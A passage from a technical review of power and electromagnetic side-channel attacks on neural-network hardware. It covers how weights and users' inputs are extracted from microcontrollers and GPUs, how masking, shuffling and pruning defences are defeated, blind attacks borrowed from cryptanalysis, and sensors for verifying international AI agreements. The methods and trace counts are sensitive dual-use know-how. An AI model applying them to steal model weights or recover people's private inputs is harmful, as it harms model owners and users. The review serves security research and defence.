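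*Kraken* also combined several moments of a trace, but Horvath and colleagues did so to attack an unmasked GPU with fewer traces, so their result doesn't show how well masking would work on a GPU.

### Multiplying in a random order

Suppose a neuron has four weights and the chip uses them in a new random order on every run. At any moment, the chip is processing the weight the attacker wants in only a quarter of the runs. The other runs add only noise, so the correlation falls to a quarter of its original value and the attacker needs 16 times as many traces. *MACPruning* (Ding, Gongye and colleagues, 2025) uses a general form of this rule. If a weight appears at the expected moment in a fraction p of the runs, the attacker needs 1/p² times as many traces. With N equally likely positions, p is 1/N, so the attacker needs N² times as many.

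Shuffling also makes the partial sums unpredictable, because each sum depends on which products came before it. The attacker has to use single products instead, and can't tell a weight of 5 from a weight of 10 that way. Ding and colleagues report that this kind of ambiguity affects 191 of the 256 possible 8-bit weights.

*BLACKJACK* (Ganesan, Fishkin and colleagues, 2023) proposed a small circuit inside a microcontroller that shuffles the order of the multiplications. The circuit divides them into groups and gives each group a counter. For ten weights and two groups, the counters start at 0 and 5. At each step the circuit picks a counter at random, the chip uses the weight at that counter's position, and the counter goes up by one. This allows 252 different orders. The full design has 16 counters for each loop and shuffles the neurons in a layer as well as the weights in a neuron.

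In simulations and chip-design software, the circuit added 2.46% to the chip's area, 3.28% to its power use and an average of 0.56% to the running time. Shuffling in software added 101% to the running time on average and 271% in the worst case.

Ganesan and colleagues claim far more security from shuffling than the 1/p² rule gives. They assume that the attacker must collect a trace for every possible order of the weights. For 64 weights there are about 10⁸⁹ orders, which would take about 4 × 10⁷⁸ years to record at 1,000 traces a second. But the attacker only needs enough traces in which the target weight is in the right place. Ganesan and colleagues needed 100 traces to copy an unprotected network, so shuffling 64 weights would raise the number to about 64² × 100, or 410,000, which would take seven minutes to record. Shuffling 128 neurons as well would raise the recording time to about 78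 days. The real effort would be greater because the attacker would also have to tell similar weights apart, but it would be nothing like 10⁷⁸ years.

The counters also shuffle less thoroughly than a fully random ordering would. The first weight in each group comes first in one run out of 16, no matter how many weights the neuron has.

Their experiment used too few traces to settle the matter. For 16 weights without shuffling, 30 traces were enough. With shuffling, the attack failed with 200 traces, and they report that it also failed with 1,000, but the 1/p² rule predicts that it would need about 7,700.

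### A leak in the shuffling itself

Ganesan and colleagues argued for special hardware because they had found a way to defeat shuffling done in software. The usual shuffling method, the Fisher–Yates algorithm, fills a list from the last place to the first. For each place, it draws a random number, divides it by the number of entries still available, and uses the remainder to choose one of them.

Ganesan and colleagues tested an ARM Cortex-M0+, a small processor with no circuit for division. It divides by repeated shifting and subtracting, and both the duration and the power use depend on the numbers. The attacker already knows the divisor, which goes down by one at each step. Ganesan and colleagues trained simple classifiers on recordings of known divisions that identified the random number from a single trace with 100% accuracy. The attacker can then work out the order, put the pieces of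 each trace back in their original places and run an ordinary correlation attack.

*Make Shuffling Great Again* offers a repair for chips already in use. If the random number is 17 and five entries are left, the algorithm needs the remainder of 17 ÷ 5, which is 2. The repaired program first multiplies 17 by a secret number, here 3, and adds a random multiple of 5, here 20. It divides the result, 71, by 5 and gets a remainder of 1. It then multiplies this by 2, a second secret number that undoes the effect of the 3, without using division. An attacker who reads the division learns 71 and 1, but not the final 2 that determines the order.

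The repair adds 4% to the running time of a shuffled layer with 100 inputs and 100 neurons, and 0.49% with 1,000 of each. In a test on a neuron with seven inputs, a correlation attack with 10,000 traces recovered only the sign of the weight. However, by the 1/p² rule, those traces are equivalent to only about 200 unshuffled ones.

The paper argues that the repair resists the attack on the division but doesn't test this. The argument has a gap because the secret numbers stay the same from run to run. In the example, a remainder of 1 therefore always leads to the same choice, whatever the secret is. The first choice determines which weight the chip uses last, so an attacker who can read the remainders could collect the runs that share a first remainder, and the same weight would come last in all of them.

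### Leaving out multiplications

A neural network can often classify an image with some pixels missing, so Ding and colleagues' MACPruning skips random pixels on each run, along with every first-layer multiplication that uses them. With the weights 3, −2 and 5 and inputs 4, 1 and 2, the partial sums are normally 12, 10 and 20. If the chip skips the second input, the sums are 12 and 22, and the chip uses the third weight one step early.

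To predict a partial sum, the attacker has to know which earlier inputs the chip used. If the chip skips half of them, the chance of guessing correctly which ones it used halves with each further weight. Compared with an unprotected chip, the attacker needs 4 times as many traces for the first weight, 16 times for the second and about 1,000 times for the fifth. Measurements on a Cortex-M4 microcontroller closely matched these predictions. Protecting only the first layer is enough, because the attacker has to recover the layers in order.

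Skipping half the pixels at random lowered the accuracy of MobileNet-V2 on CIFAR-10 photographs by 5.35%. Ding and colleagues therefore trained a map of the important pixels, which the chip always processes. With 40% of pixels marked as important and half of the others skipped, accuracy fell by 1.72% and running time rose by 0.61%.

Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues showed in *Double Strike* (January 2026) how to get around the protection through its weak point, the map. The protection's code wasn't public, so they wrote their own version from the paper that described it. The program checks whether each pixel is important and, if not, whether to skip it. The chip therefore runs a different sequence of instructions for important pixels, unimportant pixels that it processes and unimportant pixels that it skips, and each sequence has its own length and shape in the trace.

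Casalino and colleagues matched these three patterns against every trace to label each pixel. They set the skipped pixels to zero in their predictions, cut out the sections belonging to important pixels and joined them together, which lined up the traces again. They then ran an ordinary correlation attack with up to 50,000 traces on seven weights in each of five neurons:

| | Important weights recovered | Other weights recovered |
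|---|---|---|
| No protection | 24 of 25 | 10 of 10 |
| MACPruning, ordinary attack | 3 of 25 | 0 of 10 |
| MACPruning, after sorting the traces | 24 of 25 | 10 of 10 |

The researchers missed only one weight, the same one they missed without protection. They recovered the unimportant weights by accident, because this chip also leaks a weight during the next multiplication. The test favoured the attacker in some ways, since the chip ran at only 7.37 MHz and the researchers assumed that the attacker already knew all the previous weights when recovering each one.

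Rewriting the program without the checks wouldn't be enough, they argue, because skipping a multiplication still looks different from doing one. The attacker can watch repeated runs and mark as important every pixel that the chip never skips. An unimportant pixel with a 50% chance of being skipped in each run has only about a one in a million chance of never being skipped in 20 runs.

MACPruning and software shuffling failed for the same reason. Each relies on keeping a random choice secret from the attacker, but the trace can reveal that choice when the chip makes it or when the chip uses it.

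### Protecting inputs as well

Most of these protections are meant to hide weights. MaskedNet splits the inputs, so in principle it hides them too, but Dubey and colleagues didn't set out to protect users' data. If the chip used the same random numbers for every neuron in a layer, an eavesdropper who knows the weights could still recover the inputs. In the first example, they could recover the 9 and the −5 separately by horizontal analysis of one trace, then add them to get 4. Dubey and colleagues list horizontal attacks among those their evaluation doesn't cover.

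In 2022 Maji and colleagues presented a masked accelerator designed to protect both the weights and the inputs. Ganesan and colleagues report that the masking increases running time by a factor of 1.4 and area by a factor of 1.64, and note that the accelerator handles only fully connected layers.

Shuffling might protect inputs better than weights, because an eavesdropper with a single trace can't overcome the random order by recording more traces. Neither of the two shuffling papers reports a test of this. MACPruning is poorly suited to protecting inputs, because it always processes the pixels that matter most for recognising the picture.

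### GPUs that are already in use

The owner of a GPU can't add masked circuits or a shuffling unit to it. Horvath and colleagues suggest masking or shuffling against probes close to the chip, and metal shielding against antennas further away.

Masking in software would at least double the multiplications, and it would be awkward in the floating-point formats that many large models use, since those numbers don't wrap around. Shuffling looks more promising. If the software randomly reorders a matrix's 2,048 inputs before each run, a given weight is in a given position once in 2,048 runs on average, and the 1/p² rule multiplies the number of traces needed by about 4 million. The software would have to move a lot of data and prevent the traces from revealing the order.

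Metal shielding barely slows the chip's calculations, but Mohammadi and colleagues describe it as expensive and common mainly in military and industrial equipment. It also does little against an attacker who owns the device and can open it. They also list filters that smooth the supply current and circuits that add noise, both of which use extra power. When the signal is already weak, doubling the noise roughly quadruples the number of traces an attacker needs.

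## When neither the weights nor the inputs are known

An attacker who knows neither the weights nor the inputs can't predict the values a chip computes, even if the chip has no protection. This applies to someone who records a server's power use or electromagnetic emissions while it runs a company's private model on a stranger's data. Masking makes the values unpredictable deliberately, by mixing random numbers into them.

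A correlation attack fails when the weights and inputs are both unknown, because the attacker must know one factor of a product to calculate it. Attacks that recover only an outline or a label avoid this problem because they don't calculate products.

### Six readings with several explanations

In the earlier example, a chip multiplied a weight of 5 by six inputs, and the readings were 2, 2, 4, 3, 3 and 5. An attacker who knew the inputs could rule out every weight from 1 to 10 except 5 and 10. An attacker who doesn't know them has to guess the inputs as well, and many guesses fit perfectly, including these:

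| Weight | Inputs | Products | 1 bits in the inputs | 1 bits in the products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (true) | 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 | 5, 10, 15, 25, 35, 55 | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 | 2, 2, 4, 3, 3, 5 |
| 1 | 3, 3, 15, 7, 7, 31 | 3, 3, 15, 7, 7, 31 | 2, 2, 4, 3, 3, 5 | 2, 2, 4, 3, 3, 5 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 5, 7, 7, 31 | 3, 3, 15, 21, 21, 93 | 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 5 | 2, 2, 4, 3, 3, 5 |

All three predict the readings with a correlation of 1. A weight of 1 can explain any readings, because the attacker can always find an input with the right number of 1 bits. Recording more runs doesn't help by itself, since each run adds a reading and an unknown input.

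Some wrong guesses give the right products. If an input of 3 is multiplied by weights of 6 and 4, the products are 18 and 12. An input of 6 and weights of 3 and 2 give the same products. In general, multiplying an input by some nonzero number c in every run and dividing all of its weights by c leaves every product and partial sum unchanged. Even an attacker who measured all of these exactly couldn't tell the two versions apart. Each input has its own c, so a first layer with 784 inputs has 784 unknown scales.

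Outside knowledge can resolve many of these ambiguities. Whole-number formats allow only a few values of c, because the weights must still be whole numbers after being divided by c, and the inputs must still fit the format after being multiplied by c. If a pixel's brightest value over many runs is probably 255, that also fixes its scale.

### Why recovery may still be possible

None of this proves that recovery is impossible. Suppose a layer has 10 inputs and 20 neurons, and the attacker records 100 runs. The 200 weights stay the same while the inputs change, so there are 200 + 1,000 = 1,200 unknown numbers, or 9,600 bits if each number has 8 bits. Each input is multiplied by 20 weights in every run, giving 20,000 products. Even if the attacker learned only one bit from the reading of each product, they would have about twice the 9,600 bits needed.

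That count suggests that the readings could determine the weights and inputs, apart from their scales, but it doesn't give the attacker a way to find them. Correlation power analysis is practical because the attacker can test one weight at a time. Trying combinations of weights and inputs quickly becomes infeasible.

The attacker can avoid this search if the trace also leaks information about each input. A chip usually has to load an input before multiplying it, and the signal at that moment may vary with the input's Hamming weight. In the example, the true inputs have Hamming weights of 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3. The attacker can then pair each input reading with its product reading, which gives (1, 2), (1, 2), (2, 4), (2, 3), (3, 3) and (3, 5).

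A weight of 1 fails on the first pair, because multiplying by 1 can't turn one 1 bit into two. A weight of 3 fails on (2, 3), because multiplying a number with two 1 bits by 3 always gives a product with two or four 1 bits, never three. For example, 3 × 3 = 9 (1001) and 5 × 3 = 15 (1111). A weight of 9 fits (2, 3) but fails on (3, 3). Only 5 and its repeated doublings, such as 10 and 20, fit all six pairs.

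The attacker still doesn't know any of the inputs, since the first could be 1, 2, 4 or 8. But once they have the weights, they can attack the inputs in the usual way.

### How blind attacks work on ciphers

Blind side-channel analysis is cryptographers' name for an attack that uses only traces, without the messages a device encrypts or the results. They developed it because an attacker often can't see the numbers that enter and leave a cipher. For example, in a common way of encrypting long messages, the device mixes each block with the previous result before encrypting it.

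*Using the Joint Distributions of a Cryptographic Function in Side Channel Analysis* (Linge, Dumas and Lambert-Lacroix, 2013) introduced the method. In AES, the chip combines a message byte m with a key byte k by exclusive-or and looks up the result in an S-box to get a new byte y. The attacker doesn't know m, k or y, but can estimate the Hamming weights of m and y from two moments in each trace. Each Hamming weight is from 0 to 8, so there are 81 possible pairs, and how often each pair occurs depends on k.

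The attacker calculates in advance how often each pair should occur for each of the 256 possible key bytes. They then count the pairs in the traces and choose the key byte whose predicted frequencies are closest to the observed ones.

The attacker can turn readings into Hamming weights without a practice device because the bytes inside a cipher look random. Of the 256 possible bytes, one has no 1 bits, eight have one, 28 have two, and so on. The attacker sorts the readings by size and labels the lowest 1 in 256 as Hamming weight 0, the next 8 in 256 as weight 1, and so on up to weight 8.

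Without the S-box, the attacker could only pair m with the exclusive-or of m and k, and those pairs reveal how many of the key's bits are 1 but not which ones. Multiplication reveals more than the exclusive-or because its carries mix the bits, but less than the S-box because doubling a weight doesn't change the pairs.

In an experiment on an ATMega2561, an 8-bit microcontroller, Linge and colleagues tried the attack on every pair of the 50 moments when the signal varied most between runs. The 16 best results included ten of the 16 key bytes, and the calculation took less than two minutes. The attack didn't show where in the key each byte belonged, and the researchers estimated that about 2⁷⁰ keys (roughly 10²¹) remained to be tested.

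That estimate seems to assume that the attacker knows which ten results are right and which places they fill. Otherwise, about 2⁹⁶ keys would remain. They also found seven key bytes of a masked cipher, in the right order, but used only traces that shared the same unknown mask setting. This took five days.

*Breaking the Blindfold*, by Rezaeezade, Yap and colleagues, describes how Clavier and Reynaud (2017) later improved the method. They estimated Hamming weights from the signal's variance instead of by sorting. They also calculated how probable each key was, which worked better than comparing frequencies. They demonstrated their attack on unprotected AES on another 8-bit microcontroller, but tested masked versions without known messages only in simulation.

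Rezaeezade and colleagues used 50 moments for each number instead of one. For AES, a clustering program divided the traces into 81 groups, one for each possible pair, and a sorting rule labelled each group. Many labels were wrong. But neural networks tend to learn the general pattern in their training data before they memorise the exceptions, so the researchers trained a network on these traces and used it to label the rest.

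They tried this on four sets of real recordings. The table gives the average rank of the correct value among all candidates, where 0 means it came first.

| Secret | Chip | Candidates | Better of the two earlier methods | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES key byte | 8-bit | 256 | 218 | 3.05 |
| AES key byte, with randomly shifted traces | 8-bit | 256 | 67 | 2.4 |
| Kyber secret number | 32-bit | 3,329 | 1,242 | 2.01 |
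| ASCON key byte | 32-bit | 256 | 77 | 2 |

Kyber is a newer key-exchange standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and ASCON is a cipher for small devices. The last column uses the same network type and labelling method throughout, though other combinations did better on some targets. The best combination for AES always ranked the correct byte first after 901 traces, but an attacker who didn't know the key couldn't have told in advance which combination to use.

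The researchers also gave themselves a considerable advantage by using each number's true Hamming weights, which a blind attacker doesn't have. They correlated the traces with these Hamming weights to find the 50 most revealing moments for each number. Linge and colleagues instead picked moments by how much the signal varies, which doesn't require knowing the Hamming weights. The researchers left attacks on masked devices for future work.

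### What would be harder in a neural network

No published blind attack seems to recover a neural network's actual weights or inputs. The classification by Horváth and colleagues lists none, and the 2026 attacks on weights by Casalino and colleagues, Horvath and colleagues, and Fillo and colleagues all relied on inputs that the attacker supplied.

The attack on Kyber comes closest to this case, because there too the chip multiplies a fixed secret number by changing, unknown ones. However, Kyber keeps only the remainder after dividing each product by 3,329. This scrambles the bits, so doubling the secret usually changes the Hamming weights. An ordinary product in a neural network has no such step, so a weight and its double still give the same Hamming weights.

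Noise would be the biggest obstacle on a large accelerator. In an ordinary attack on weights, the attacker knows the inputs exactly and only the readings are noisy. A blind attacker must also estimate the inputs from noisy readings. If the readings at one moment have a correlation of r₁ with the input's Hamming weight, and the readings at another have a correlation of r₂ with the product's, the correlation between the two sets of readings is the correlation between the two Hamming weights multiplied by r₁ × r₂.

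On a simple microcontroller like the one Fillo and colleagues attacked, both correlations could be high and the loss small. On the GPU in *BarraCUDA*, the correlation was around 0.001. The product of two such correlations is a millionth, so by the rule N ≈ (4/ρ)² the attacker would need about 16 trillion traces. Recording them would take more than 20,000 years at *BarraCUDA*'s rate of 2 million a day.

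Accelerators would also make it hard to separate the two readings. When Rezaeezade and colleagues attacked ASCON, several numbers leaked at overlapping moments, and most of their combinations did badly until they chose seven moments per number with little overlap. An accelerator often loads new inputs while it multiplies the previous ones, and many multipliers work at once, so the numbers may not leak at separate moments.

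The sorting rule would fail too, because it relies on evenly distributed data. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black, so their Hamming weight is 0, but the rule would give that label to only one reading in 256. An attacker could instead calculate the expected frequencies from similar images, but a wrong guess about what the camera films would distort the predictions for every candidate weight. Data in deeper layers is also uneven, because ReLU produces many zeros.

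For 8-bit weights, the attacker has to calculate 256 sets of frequencies, as for a key byte. For 32-bit floating-point weights, the number is 4.3 billion, although a coarser search might find an approximate value. On many accelerators the signal depends on partial sums rather than products, so after the first step the attacker has to account for several unknown weights and inputs at once.

Every neuron in a fully connected layer receives the same inputs, which could help a blind attacker. The attacker could pair two products that share an input without seeing that input. How often each pair of the products' Hamming weights occurs depends on the two network weights, and two 8-bit weights have 65,536 combinations to test. A layer with 20 neurons gives 190 such pairs of products for every input. This approach looks worth trying on a slow microcontroller that computes one product at a time.

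### Recovering the weights from a copy first

An attacker can often avoid the problem by making either the weights or the inputs known. For example, all units of a smart camera that run the same software usually contain the same weights. The attacker buys one, shows it known images and extracts the weights, then records the power use or emissions of someone else's camera and uses the weights to recover the images it captures.

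Maji and colleagues demonstrated attacks on both weights and inputs on a small microcontroller, as Batina and colleagues had in their 2018 preprint. The preprint's attack on weights needs known inputs, although its abstract describes an eavesdropper who can only measure emissions. Published attacks on GPUs have recovered only some of the weights and none of the inputs.

The attacker can recover the inputs after extracting only the first layer's weights, because that layer multiplies the inputs directly. This avoids the errors that build up from layer to layer, though errors in the first layer's weights still affect the result. If all the weights that multiply one pixel are 10% too large, the recovered pixel will be about 9% too dark. If the errors differ from weight to weight, they mostly lower the correlation for the correct pixel value, which matters because the attacker has only one trace.

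An attacker who can run their own inputs through the device may not need the weights, because they can use recordings of known inputs instead, as in the 2018 template attack by Wei and colleagues. Either way, the attacker has to run their own data through a device with the same weights. An outsider can't do this if only a company's staff can use the model.

### Finding the point where a neuron switches on

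The attack in *A Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Non-Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (Coqueret, Sentieys and colleagues, 2024) needs to read from the traces only whether each neuron's total is positive or negative. It assumes that the attacker knows the architecture, can send the network as many inputs of their choice as they like, sees only the category it outputs and has no practice device.

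The leak comes from a version of ReLU that always takes the same time, which Maji and colleagues had proposed to stop the timing attack they had found. The program copies the total's sign across 32 bits to make a mask of all 1s for a positive total and all 0s for a negative one. Combining this mask with the total keeps a positive total and turns a negative one into zero. The mask's Hamming weight is either 32 or 0, the largest difference possible for a 32-bit number.

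Coqueret and colleagues recorded the electromagnetic emissions of a Cortex-M7 while it processed random inputs, and a clustering program sorted the traces into two groups. The attacker doesn't have to know at first which group corresponds to the neuron being on. They take one input from each group, test the input halfway between them, and keep halving the interval until they reach the point where the neuron switches.

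For example, suppose a neuron has weights 3 and −2 and a bias of −4. With inputs (0, 0) the total is −4, and with (4, 0) it is 8. At the midpoint, (2, 0), the total is 2, so the switch lies between x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 2. At (1, 0) the total is −1, so it lies between 1 and 2. The search converges on x₁ = 4/3, where the total is zero. Another search might find (2, 1), where the total is also zero, and the two points determine the line 3x₁ − 2x₂ = 4. A neuron with weights 6 and −4 and a bias of −8 has the same line, so the attacker recovers only the ratios of the weights and bias, as in the timing attack by Maji and colleagues.

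To copy the network, the attacker needs only the ratios and the right sign for each neuron, since reversing all of a neuron's weights would switch it on when it should be off. The researchers compared the groups of traces across neurons, which reduced the sign problem to one choice between two options for each layer. To read someone else's inputs by correlation, an attacker would also need each first-layer neuron's true scale, because the bits of a product depend on it.

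The method identified the state of all 12 neurons in a test with 10,000 traces. For the full extractions, the researchers assumed that a single trace always gives the right answer:

| Network | Weights and biases | Inputs sent | Accuracy of original | Accuracy of copy | Same answer as original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 1,721,802 | about 67 million | 54.3% | 54.0% | 93.2% |
| Shortened MobileNet | 5,234 | about 460,000 | 59.7% | 59.2% | 88.4% |

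In the MobileNet, the largest weight error grew from about 0.000002 in the first layer to about 0.05 in the eleventh. The last layer has no ReLU, so the researchers had to train a replacement for it. When they used the original last layer, the copy agreed with the original network on 99.56% of images, so most of the disagreement came from that layer.

The attacker has to choose every input in these searches because each test depends on the result of the last one. Only the step that sorts traces into two groups would work on someone else's data. An eavesdropper could learn which neurons had the same state in two runs, but could infer little about the inputs from this without the weights.

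### Sensors for checking AI agreements

Power and electromagnetic sensors could also have a legitimate use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check that others follow agreed rules on large AI systems, such as a rule that developers must assess a powerful model's risks before releasing it widely. One of the six approaches it discusses is to attach sensors to chips in data centres and compare the measurements with the work the owner has declared.

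The sensors would mainly help account for the total amount of computing. If the owner is hiding other work, the declared work may look unnecessarily slow, the chips may use more power than the declared work requires, or the signal may not have the expected pattern. Baker and colleagues caution that such measurements are imprecise, so they suit agreements that can tolerate a small amount of undeclared computing. Researchers still have to work out how to predict the power use of a given job.

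An inspector who knew neither the model nor its inputs could see when the chips were busy and roughly how much work they did. Better sensors might reveal the types and sizes of the layers. No published method would give the inspector the weights or the users' questions, which is reassuring for the owner. But the inspector couldn't tell from the sensors alone whether the chips were running the model that had passed the safety tests or a different model of the same design.

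To fill this gap, Baker and colleagues propose rerunning random parts of the declared work on separate chips that both sides trust. The owner would control what information leaves the facility housing these chips, and the inspectors would make sure nobody had tampered with them. If the chips had both the weights and the inputs, they could also help predict what the sensors should record, and checking a prediction is much easier than extracting an unknown weight.

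The risks change if the inspector knows either the weights or the inputs. If the model is public, a sensor close enough to the chip could in principle reveal users' inputs, although each input usually appears only once, and nobody has published such an attack on a GPU. If the model is secret but both parties agree on test inputs, the inspector has the known inputs that a correlation attack on the weights requires. The 8-bit attack in *BarraCUDA* took about 300,000 traces per weight, so a few test runs would reveal very little, but repeating them for days next to a high-resolution sensor could reveal much more.

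Baker and colleagues recognise that someone could build a spying function into a sensor, so they suggest that both sides agree on a simple, open design, inspect the sensors and physically limit how much data they can send. A data limit would be particularly effective against weight extraction, which requires billions of readings per second over a huge number of runs. Accounting for total power use needs far fewer readings.

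The number of sensors affects secrecy as well. Accurate checks might require one for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but less precise. It would also add together the signals of all the chips in the rack, making it harder for an inspector to extract anyone's weights.
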